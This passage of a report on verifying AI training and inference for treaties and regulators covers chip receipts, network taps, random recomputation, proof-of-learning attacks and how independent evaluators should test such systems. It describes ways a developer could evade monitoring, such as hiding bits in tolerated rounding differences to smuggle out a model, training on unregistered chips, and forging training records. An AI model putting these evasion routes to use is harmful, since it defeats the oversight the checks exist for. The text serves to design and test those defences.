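Finally, the record may start too late. If the starting weights came from a secret earlier run, every later step will still pass the audit. The auditor can rule this out if the developer generated the starting weights from a public random seed. It's harder to rule out training data that a secret model wrote, because text looks much the same whoever produced it.

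### Did training stay under a compute limit?

Some proposed rules limit the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. For a standard language model, a common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is under a limit of 10^25.

An auditor who has confirmed the model's size and the amount of data can do this multiplication herself. Reruns and error bounds help her confirm that the recorded steps are real, but a developer that wants to stay under a limit has no reason to invent steps and would instead leave some out.

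Proposals for *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* would move the counting to the chips. A secure processor beside each AI chip, in a case that reveals tampering, would monitor the chip and enforce agreed rules. The processor could regularly sign receipts recording how many operations the chip had performed and for which training run. An auditor would add up the receipts for a run, along with those for any earlier run that produced its starting weights, and compare the total with the limit. If each chip numbers its receipts in order, the auditor could detect a missing one from the gap in the numbers.

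These accounts cover only registered chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 10,000 chips reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. A developer with 1,000 unregistered chips could reach the same total in under ten months without producing any receipts.

The total may also be the wrong thing to verify. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that the total can't expose covert development because it reveals too little about what the chips were doing. For example, a developer could declare that its chips are serving customers but use them to generate training data for a new model.

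### Why checking declared work can't reveal undeclared work

If a developer declares 10,000 jobs and secretly runs one more, an auditor could rerun all 10,000 and find every one correct without learning anything about the secret job. Similarly, an accountant could check every invoice and still miss cash sales that nobody recorded.

Better proofs or tighter error bounds can't show that a developer did no undeclared training, because they all start from a claim that somebody has made. To show this, the auditor needs a list that the developer didn't write, such as a list of all its chips, and an account of what each chip did. Even then, the developer could hide secret work among other jobs on monitored chips, or run it on chips missing from the list.

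### Network taps and random recomputation

Cankaya's system, designed for an agreement between rival states, is meant to catch secret work on monitored chips. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The design is a working draft, and nobody has built the full system.

The design divides a data center into closed units, each of which can communicate with the outside only through monitored cables. For a service that answers customers, a unit might have a few hundred chips. The verifier installs a *network tap*, a device that copies passing data, on each cable. A customer's request would then go through these steps:

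1. The request enters the unit and the answer leaves. The tap hashes both, along with everything else on the cable, without interpreting any of it.
2. The tap sends only the hashes, over a fiber that splits so that the prover and the verifier receive identical copies. The prover keeps the underlying data and writes a manifest that describes what each group of hashes represents.
3. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The prover has to supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside its own facility. If the data is missing or has the wrong hash, the prover fails.
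4. The isolated computers include one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each reruns the declared computation and compares the result with the recorded one.
5. If the computers agree with one another, they release a very short verdict. When everything is in order, this might be just the hashes that the verifier picked.

The taps largely solve the problem of missing records. They hash all traffic whether or not the prover declares it, so a secret job that sends out its results leaves hashes that the prover must account for in the manifest. The verifier no longer has to trust the prover to log everything, but she must still be sure that data can't leave by another route. Cankaya therefore requires guards, cabling inspections, and sensors for suspicious radio signals and sounds.

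Random sampling keeps the work manageable because the number of checks doesn't depend on the size of the data center. If 3,000 random checks all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the records are false. With 300 checks, the limit is about 1%.

The system doesn't need a blockchain. Both governments have the same hashes from the start, so neither can rewrite the record without the other noticing. Cankaya notes that the prover could block hashes on their way to the verifier, and suggests that the taps could sign Merkle roots to guard against this. A public ledger would be useful mainly if other countries also needed convincing.

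#### How much tolerance can rivals allow?

Cankaya wants the prover to record its whole setup so that the reruns match exactly, because a prover could hide messages in any difference that the verifier tolerates. Suppose one token in 100 is so close to a tie that the verifier has to accept either of two choices. The prover can then hide one bit in each such token by choosing between them. A data center that produces a million tokens per second could leak 10,000 bits per second this way, or 108 MB a day, which is enough to smuggle out a secretly trained 16 GB model in about five months.

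Exact matching doesn't eliminate false alarms, because faulty memory and software bugs also cause mismatches. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day. Even one false alarm per million jobs would produce several unexplained mismatches a day between governments that already distrust each other. The agreement will collapse if the verifier treats them all as cheating, but if she accepts every excuse, a cheater can pass off violations as malfunctions.

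Cankaya says the two sides need to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, but doesn't specify a procedure. A dispute game would be a sensible first stage. It could narrow the mismatch to one operator for engineers from both sides to examine, although it couldn't show whether the error was deliberate.

#### Work that stays inside the unit

The design is closer to working for inference than for training. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange huge amounts of data, so the closed unit might have to include the whole cluster. Otherwise, the taps would have to sample the much faster cables inside the cluster.

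A tap also can't detect a job while its results remain in the unit. As an optional remedy, Cankaya proposes filling a machine's memory with random data and then requesting randomly chosen pieces of it under a deadline. If the machine returns them correctly and on time, it has no room left for a hidden model.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping memory every few minutes, so that new checkpoints disappear before a developer can finish copying them to the machines that would use them. Cankaya's method would be too slow for this, since it would take tens of minutes for the working memory of one unit. The post also suggests making developers account for more than 95% of their computation. In a data center with 100,000 chips, the other 5% could still perform 10^25 operations in about 58 days at the speed assumed earlier.

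*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares the current flowing into a GPU with a reference recording to test whether the current fits the declared work. The tests include incomplete and corrupt references, which matter because a prover that can tamper with the reference could make secret training look normal.

### Chips that nobody has declared

None of these methods helps with a data center the verifier doesn't know about. Finding one is mostly a job for inspectors, export officials and intelligence agencies.

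A shared ledger could help countries track AI chips from the factory. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China under which both would know where all the AI chips are. Chip factories, buyers and data centers would have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. If the registry were kept on a shared ledger, neither country could change a chip's recorded owner without the other noticing. But the oracle problem would remain, since a factory could still make chips that it never registers.

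Inspectors can count chips and examine cables and seals, but they can't verify a computation by looking at the hardware. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that, without special tools, someone in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is computing.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, therefore proposes combining methods. One scheme needs specialized verification hardware in data centers and a separate data center, already verified by both sides, that can run checks on secret data. Satellite images and intelligence would help each state estimate how many chips and how much power the other has.

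One deliberately pessimistic assumption is that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered sites with little loss of efficiency, so the rules have to cover small data centers as well as large ones. Small data centers are much harder to find, because a site with 1,000 chips might use only 1.5 megawatts and look like an ordinary industrial building from above.

Inspections can't completely rule out a hidden site, so governments have to decide how much doubt they can accept. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on this in 1963. They were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests, but seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, and both numbers were political judgments.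 The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

### Can a verifier check a model without learning its secrets?

Rerunning a computation requires the model's weights, which may be a laboratory's most valuable secret. A state's models may also process military information. Neither the US nor the Chinese government will give its models to strangers who are rewarded for finding errors.

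In Cankaya's design, the verifier's computers instead work inside the prover's facility, where the data is, and the prover checks each message before passing it on. The prover also converts the light signal to an electrical one and back, which removes anything hidden in the light itself. The verifier receives a copy of the forwarded signal and the prover receives a copy of the original, so each can see whether the other has altered anything.

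Some risk remains because the verifier's machines handle the actual weights. Cankaya thinks even a leak of a few bits could matter, and a deliberate machine failure can leak one bit. The two sides would therefore agree on a maximum failure rate.

In this design, each side trusts its own computers, and both inspect only simple parts such as the glass splitters. Using one computer that both sides trust would be simpler, but Cankaya considers this nearly impossible for rival states. Researchers in nuclear arms control tried for three decades to build such electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

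Zero-knowledge proofs would keep the weights off the verifier's machines. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that proofs like FlashProve's could contribute to "a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements". Such proofs would be a good replacement for the isolated computers if they required little enough computation, but the verifier would still need the taps and inspections to find undeclared work.

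Greater assurance may mean less secrecy. War on the Rocks considers an agreement under which two countries declare large training runs in advance, and warns that each additional check may reveal something strategically valuable. Limiting the checks protects those secrets but leaves more doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more checks.

### Should governments build the tools before they have an agreement?

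Harack and colleagues point out that states may not be able to reach mutually beneficial deals if neither can check on the other. Late in the Cold War, new ways of verifying missiles made previously unrealistic agreements possible, including the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces.

Without verification tools, an agreement would also require governments to give up more. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026) argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verification tools would let the data centers resume permitted work. The author isn't an expert and relied heavily on AI agents for the research, but the argument is convincing, because a government would find it much easier to give up some training runs than its whole AI industry.

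Developing verification methods may make sense even for people who doubt that AI should slow down. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't sure that the benefits of slowing AI would outweigh the drawbacks. They still recommend faster work on verification, as part of a set of policies meant to be cheap or useful even if the risks they worry about prove unlikely.

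The field is small but active. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* calls verification an "orphaned problem" that many influential people notice but nobody takes responsibility for. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May 2026 meeting where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed recomputation, sensors, cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware. According to Cankaya, the engineering company Amodo Design is studying network taps and has run early experiments on wiping memory.

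The tools are not ready yet. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't verify rules about data-center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Cankaya wants a system that governments could install in weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. But that assumes a long list of problems has already been solved. For example, nobody has published how much of the traffic leaving an AI data center a manifest could account for. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a timing test over a network can identify which server's memory holds a piece of data.

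Immature tools could create false confidence. A state that wants to cheat can build a copy of the verification system and practice against it in secret, then use only the attacks that work reliably. The best defense is for friendly experts to attack the system first, which takes time. If the five-year estimate is about right, governments that start developing the tools only after signing an agreement will spend its first years relying on satellites, inspectors and closed data centers.

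## What would an independent evaluation have to test?

Nearly every test result for these methods comes from the people who built them. That is normal for new research, but a regulator relying on them needs evidence from someone with nothing to gain from a good result.

### What outside scrutiny exists?

The most common kind of independent evaluation is peer review. TAO appeared at EuroSys, TOPLOC at ICML, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* at the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning. Reviewers judge whether a paper's argument and experiments make sense, but they don't usually repeat the experiments. Verde, FlashProve-Next and Cankaya's study of exact matching circulated as preprints, which authors can post without review.

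Some conferences also offer *artifact evaluation*, in which a separate committee tries to run a paper's software and reproduce its main results. Yao and colleagues don't mention one for TAO. Passing one would show that the software produces the published numbers, but not that the experiments were the right ones.

In a security audit, hired specialists search the code for mistakes that an attacker could exploit. There seems to be no published audit of TAO, VeriLLM, FlashProve or Verifiable Compute.

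Replications are rare. The best example of outside testing is probably by Szász and colleagues, who ran eight published verifiers on networks designed to make them give wrong results. Competitors have also made useful criticisms, such as Solberg's point about FlashProve's one-token default.

Outsiders should be able to test FlashProve fairly easily. The prover, both verifiers and the formal proofs are public, and Help Net Security reports that the prover needs one 80 GB GPU and about 290 GB of ordinary memory. But according to Ticong, the repository describes the software as an unmaintained research artifact, so anyone who finds a bug may have to fix it themselves.

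### How outsiders broke proof-of-learning

In 2021, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed *proof-of-learning*, a way for a developer to show that it had trained a model. The developer saves checkpoints during training, along with the data used between them. A verifier repeats the training between some of the checkpoints and accepts the record if each result is close enough to the next checkpoint. The inventors argued that forging such a record would take at least as much work as training the model. The scheme passed peer review at a leading security conference and withstood the attacks its inventors tried.

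A different group reported in *Adversarial Examples for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) that forged records could pass the check and took less work to produce than training. Members of the original team re-examined the scheme in *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) and found that nobody could yet prove it secure. Training is noisy, so the verifier has to allow some deviation, but nobody understood the noise well enough to choose a tolerance that would provably accept honest records and reject forged ones.

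Later work repaired parts of the scheme. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) had the developer commit in advance to the random seed used in training, which leaves less freedom to invent a training history afterward. They also checked the model for signs that it had learned from the declared data, and reported catching every attack then known. The rounding logs of Srivastava, Arora and Boneh address the tolerance problem by making exact replay possible. Others have pursued the weaker goal of making forgery unprofitable instead of impossible.

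These repairs address the published attacks, but a new one might still succeed. Reuel and colleagues still listed proof of learning as an open problem in 2025.

TAO is now roughly where proof-of-learning was in 2021. It has passed peer review, it depends on a measured tolerance, and only its designers have published attacks on it.

### Write down the claim first

An evaluator can't refute a claim like "our AI is verifiable" until the developer says who might cheat, what they can do, and how often the check may fail.

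Song defines the threat and the detection targets well for FlashProve-Next. It assumes that the provider may be completely dishonest, holds all the keys, can collude with customers, and can throw away a proof and try again. The verifier has only the commitment to the model, the request, the response and the proof. Song also gives the shares of bad computation and of wrongly chosen tokens that the system should catch, and a limit on the chance that it fails to catch them.

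Song also states what the system doesn't cover. It excludes a provider that runs the full computation and then changes a few tokens. For the question about two medicines, this may matter more than the rest of the claim, because changing one "no" to "yes" could be the only thing the provider does wrong. Song also excludes a contrived shortcut that could skip an estimated 70% of the work of processing a prompt. Nobody has measured how much this would damage the answers. An evaluator might reasonably accept these exclusions, but a regulator needs to see them reported alongside the result.

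In the threat model for TAO's attack tests, only the provider cheats. An evaluator would have to write a broader one in which the other parties can cheat too.

An independent evaluation would also need to judge each claim separately. Liu divides the auditability of a trained network into six properties and tests each on its own, because a system can pass one and fail another, which a single overall score would not show.

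### Test chips and inputs that the designers didn't use

An easy first test of TAO would be to set the thresholds using three of its four calibration chips, try honest runs on the fourth, and repeat until each chip has been left out once. If the thresholds wrongly flag honest runs on the omitted chip, they would probably do the same on next year's chips.

The evaluators could then test other manufacturers' chips, shorter number formats, newer drivers and different batch sizes. Yao and colleagues expect TAO to work on Google's TPUs after recalibration, but report no tests on them.

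Six chips, three software versions and four batch sizes make 72 set-ups for each number format. The provider could use any of these and the challenger any other, which gives 2,556 pairs. The evaluators can cover them all by running each input once on every set-up, saving the results and comparing them afterward.

The inputs need to be varied too. Yao and colleagues ran their attack tests on Qwen3-8B using the first tenth of the passages in a collection of web text. A real service also receives computer code, long conversations and questions in many languages.

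The evaluation should include inputs chosen to make honest machines disagree. In TAO, a successful challenger receives part of the provider's penalty, so a dishonest customer could search for an input that causes unusually large disagreement, submit it, and challenge the answer. TAO's published tests used ordinary inputs. Song's target for false alarms explicitly includes prompts designed to cause trouble.

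### Run blind trials

In a blind trial, the auditors don't know which answers came from an altered model. One team runs the service, and a third party randomly chooses which questions that team answers with the approved model and which with an altered one. The auditors receive only what they would have in practice, and the third party keeps the list secret until they have submitted their verdicts. This prevents them from adjusting a threshold, even unconsciously, after learning the right answers.

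Song's list of realistic ways to cheat is a good starting point for the altered versions:

- a smaller, older or distilled model
- quantized weights or a quantized cache
- skipped layers or fewer active parts of the network
- a shortened conversation history
- different hidden instructions, or less reasoning than promised
- draft text from a faster model that the main model never checked
- a stored answer to a similar question

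The trial should vary both how the provider cheats and how often. A method that catches a provider who uses a small model for every answer may miss one who uses it for one answer in a hundred. The trial should also include questions where the model gives nearly equal probability to its leading candidates for the next word, since the earlier tests of TAO mostly involved attempts to force very unlikely words.

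Evaluators should report missed cheating and false alarms separately, because a regulator can't tell from overall accuracy how many alarms are false. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is false, and the check catches 99% of false answers but also rejects 0.3% of honest ones. Among a million answers, it correctly flags 990 and wrongly flags 2,997, so about three-quarters of its alarms are false even though its overall accuracy is 99.7%.

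### Leave records out on purpose

Most published tests of logging systems alter a record and check whether the software detects the change. Missing records are harder to detect, and the evaluation should include some.

The evaluators could send requests through ordinary customer accounts and keep the answers. The service's operators would leave some of these requests out of the log, and the auditors would try to identify them. If the operators omit 1% of requests at random, 300 test requests have a 95% chance of including at least one that is missing from the log.

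A dishonest provider wouldn't choose at random which answers to hide. If it hides only dangerous answers about medicines, and one request in 100,000 produces such an answer, then 300 random requests have about a 0.3% chance of producing one. The evaluators should therefore ask the questions whose answers a provider would most want to hide.

Evaluators should also run a few jobs that have no customer, such as a small training run, on a server that isn't connected to the log. A system that misses these jobs fails if it claims to record everything, but can still pass if it claims only to protect existing records.

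### Break the coordinator and bribe the committee

Dispute systems depend on messages arriving on time. A TAO dispute over Qwen3-8B took 13 rounds, which means 26 deadlines if each side has to act once per round. If each deadline has a 0.1% chance of being missed, somebody will be late in about 2.6% of disputes, and the rules penalize late parties even if they are honest. Evaluators should therefore measure delays on a busy network, which the published tests did not do.

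The evaluators should also shut the coordinator down halfway through a dispute, have it deliver one side's messages late, and have it show different commitments to different people. These tests would show how much trust a central coordinator requires.

To test the committee, the evaluators could give some of the seats to people told to vote together. If they have a majority, a false result will stand. This wouldn't refute TAO, which assumes an honest majority, but the evaluators could measure how hard a majority is to obtain. For example, they could try to register one company under 50 names or predict which members the system will draw. They could also check whether an outsider can later tell from the public record that the verdict was wrong.

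### Count all the costs

The 0.3% overhead that Yao and colleagues report for TAO covers only the software settings. A full account would also include saving intermediate results, posting commitments, recalibrating after updates, and the work of everyone involved in a dispute. Rerunning computations would probably add the most overhead, since auditing 5% of the answers would alone add more than 15 times the published figure.

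Overhead also depends on how busy the service is. Help Net Security puts FlashProve's overhead at about 72 times the normal GPU time across runs, and about 94 times under the heaviest load tested. Both figures matter because a provider has to buy enough chips for its busiest hour.

Customers might have to wait longer for an answer, or get a slightly worse one because the provider switched to an integer model. Evaluators should measure both effects on the same service and in the same period as the security tests. Otherwise, a developer could report security results from a slow, secure version and speed results from a faster, less secure one.

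### Set the pass mark before testing

One of Liu's results shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. Liu combined rules from eight trained networks into a single policy for balancing a pole, and it scored 42 points higher than the network Liu chose for comparison after training. But the best of the eight scored 294 points higher than the combined policy. Liu discloses this and calls the comparison exploratory, but a less careful developer could have reported only the 42-point gain.

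Evaluators can avoid choosing their criteria to fit the results by publishing a plan before testing. The plan should include the number of runs, the pass mark for each claim, and the acceptable reasons for discarding a run. It should also say when testing stops, because an evaluator who can stop at any time could keep testing until the results happen to look good. Evaluators could put a hash of the plan in a transparency log to prove that they wrote it before testing.

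### What can zero failures show?

In the tests of TAO, 1,000 honest runs per model produced no false alarms. This doesn't mean that the false alarm rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent runs is

(1 − p)^n

The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

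If 1,000 runs produce no false alarms, the evaluators can say with 95% confidence only that the false alarm rate is below about 0.3%. If a service handled a million requests a day and someone checked them all, that rate could mean up to about 3,000 disputes a day between people who had done nothing wrong.

A false alarm rate of 0.3% would hardly affect deterrence. In the earlier example with a 5% chance of catching a cheater, it would raise the minimum penalty from $16 to about $17. But false alarms would probably matter more to the honest providers who had to fight the disputes.

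The same formula applies to attacks. Yao and colleagues made 1,250 attempts per model to beat the measured thresholds, and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate for this kind of attack is about 0.24%. But they used only 250 inputs and tried five wrong answers for each. Some inputs may be hard to attack, in which case all five attempts fail for the same reason. If only the inputs count as independent, the upper limit is about 1.2%. The right limit is probably between the two.

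Yao and colleagues' example of how to choose a penalty assumes that TAO misses 0.1% of fraud. Their attack tests can't confirm a rate that low on either count.

The problem is worse if false alarms depend mainly on the type of chip, because the relevant sample is then four chips, however many runs each one performs. With n = 4, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 53%. Even if the four were a random sample of all chips, which they aren't, the result would be consistent with false alarms on half of all chip types.

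Song wants an honest service to fail to produce a proof at most once in 2^20 responses, or about one in a million. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about 3.1 million responses without a failure. Song's 1.85 million blocks without a failure fall well short of this, because each proof checks many blocks. If the blocks are independent, each could still fail up to 1.6 times in a million, and a proof that samples 105 of them could then fail about 170 times in a million. Song relies instead on a mathematical argument that honest runs always pass if the chip's software keeps its rounding errors within stated limits. The measurements are better seen as a check on whether the software stays within those limits.

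Requiring zero failures can also reject a good system. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%. Requiring no false alarms in 3,000 runs would achieve this, but a system with a true rate of 0.05% would pass only 22% of the time. If the evaluators use 20,000 runs and allow up to 12 false alarms, that system passes about 79% of the time, while one with a rate of 0.1% still passes less than 5% of the time.

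### Why tests can't rule out a new attack

These confidence limits apply only to future attempts of the same kind. Yao and colleagues used a standard method that repeatedly adjusts the errors in whichever direction helps the attack most, and the 0.24% limit describes how often that method would work on similar inputs. The limit doesn't cover a better method, which could work every time. The inventors of proof-of-learning could have repeated their own attacks many times without discovering the one that broke it.

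Evaluators could make the testing more varied by paying outside teams to attack the system, with a prize for any false answer that passes. If several skilled teams fail after months of work, a regulator has good reason to think that an attack is hard to find, although no formula can turn their failure into a probability.

A mathematical proof can cover attacks that nobody has thought of, because it can apply to every possible wrong result. In the random check of a matrix multiplication, for example, a wrong result has at most a 1 in 2 billion chance of passing, however the provider produced it.

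An evaluation would still have to check what a proof covers. The proof of TAO's strict rounding bound shows only that correct hardware stays within the bound. It doesn't rule out a cheater exploiting the error the bound allows. A proof also depends on its assumptions, such as the security of a hash function.

Song labels each technical claim with the kind of support it has: a proof on paper, a machine-checked proof, an assumption, a measurement, an estimate or an open question. Other developers should do the same. An evaluator could quickly rerun the machine-checked proofs and spend the rest of the budget on the assumptions and measurements.

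### When the proof is right but the program is wrong

FlashProve has some of the strongest formal support of any system in this field, but its developers admit that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may not all match.

The Lean proofs show that a slow verifier, also written in Lean, accepts only the statements that the soundness theorem covers. Someone still has to read the theorem and decide whether it means what people think it means. For instance, a badly written theorem might establish that *some* set of weights produces the answer without requiring them to be the weights the provider committed to. Lean would accept the proof, but the guarantee would be worthless. FlashProve's repository includes an interactive visualizer to help people read the theorem.

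The evaluators also have to trust Lean, which relies on a small program called a kernel to check each proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs, but that the kernel has separate versions in several programming languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another, so evaluators should check the proofs with more than one version. This is probably the easiest part of the evaluation. In another case, the organization that develops Lean checked a proof of about 17 million lines by the day after the proof was announced.

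Customers would use the fast C++ verifier, but the only assurance that it is correct is its past agreement with the Lean verifier. The most informative tests use proofs that both verifiers should reject. Evaluators could make small changes to valid proofs and look for any altered proof that the C++ verifier accepts but the Lean verifier rejects.

The C++ verifier takes 21 seconds per check on one processor thread, so a machine running 24 checks at once could test nearly 100,000 proofs a day if it had enough memory. The Lean verifier is slower, so the evaluators might use it only for proofs that the C++ verifier accepts.

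The program that generates the proofs has not been formally verified, so specialists have to read its code. Timing leaks are an obvious first thing to check, since Infobae reports that Anthropic left protection against them out of this version.

The results apply only to the code the evaluators tested. Any company using FlashProve in a real service will have to modify it, since it currently handles only short requests. The evaluation report should include a hash of the tested code so that a regulator can tell whether the service uses the same version.

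### Who could do the evaluation?

Government safety institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, may have the best access because they already test unreleased models and companies may trust them with model weights. But if the method is meant to verify a treaty, an institute would belong to one of the parties, so each side would want its own institute or a third country to repeat the evaluation.

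Standards bodies are better placed to write the tests than to run them. The US government already has a similar arrangement for encryption products, in which accredited private laboratories test each product against a published standard and NIST helps run the program that issues the certificates. An equivalent for AI verification would need an agreed standard, but the methods are still changing too quickly to set one.

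Universities can publish unfavorable results freely, but they often lack access to large models and many types of chip. Academics are also rewarded more for building new systems than for carefully testing old ones. Paid auditors have the skills and can start quickly, but a company that pays for an audit can also choose the auditor and may avoid one known to be strict.

Few experts are qualified to evaluate this work. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists authors with ties to EPFL, MIT, and two companies that build cryptographic proof systems, StarkWare and Succinct. This is a strong team, but it leaves fewer qualified people who have no connection to the project. Rivals can do some of the evaluation if they disclose their interest and publish enough for others to check.

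Independence depends mainly on the terms the evaluators work under. The developer shouldn't choose them, and their pay shouldn't depend on the result. They shouldn't hold any digital currency that a ledger project issues, since its price could rise after a good report. They need the source code, the calibration data, permission to run a dishonest version of the service on the real equipment, and the right to publish without the developer's approval.

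Computing costs shouldn't be a major obstacle. At FlashProve's reported speed, 3 million proofs of 1,024 tokens would take about 7,800 GPU-hours, or roughly $23,000 at $3 an hour. Several months of work by a few cryptographers would cost far more. A regulator could charge providers a fee and use it to pay evaluators that the regulator selects.

*AViD Workshop 2026* describes proving which version of a model is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful, partly because it would help a company detect tampering by its own staff. It would be sensible to evaluate this claim first, since regulators and AI companies would both benefit from knowing whether the method works.

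### What should the evaluators publish?

The evaluators should publish their plan, the hardware and software versions, the raw results, and every discarded run with the reason for discarding it. Readers can't use the statistics above without the discarded runs, because 1,000 clean runs mean little if the evaluators threw out five bad ones. Model weights and customers' questions can stay private, but another evaluator should be able to inspect them under the same conditions as the first.

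Disclosing working attacks requires more care. Security researchers commonly tell the developer first and allow a fixed period, often 90 days, for repairs. The evaluators can follow this practice, but they should tell the regulator immediately. When the period ends, they should publish at least the attack's existence, whether or not the developer has fixed the flaw.

The table lists developers' main claims, with a test for each and the result that would refute the claim. The limits are the ones set in the plan.

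| Claim | Test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has altered the record since its timestamp | Change, delete and reorder records, then recompute every later hash | An altered record matches the published root |
| The log is complete | Omit records, and run jobs on a server outside the log | Auditors call the log complete when jobs are missing |
| Everyone sees the same log | Give two readers different logs | Both readers' checks pass, and neither finds out |
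| Honest providers pass | Run the approved model on chips, software, formats and inputs absent from calibration | False alarms exceed the limit |
| The check catches a swapped or quantized model | Run blind trials with each kind of substitution | Detection of any listed substitution falls below the limit |
| Small errors can't change the answer | Pay outside teams to attack it, including on close decisions | A changed answer passes every check |
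| Disputes end correctly | Delay messages, stop the coordinator and plant colluding committee members | An honest party loses, or a false result stands, although the stated assumptions hold |
| The verifier accepts only true statements | Read the formal theorem, and give altered proofs to both verifiers | The verifier accepts one false statement |
| The weights stay secret | Study the proofs, their timing and the code that generates them | Someone learns more about the weights than the developer disclosed |
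| The developer trained the model as stated | Ask outside teams to forge a training record | The verifier accepts a forged record that cost less than training |
| The overhead is low | Measure the whole service at normal and peak load, including audits and disputes | The total cost exceeds the limit |
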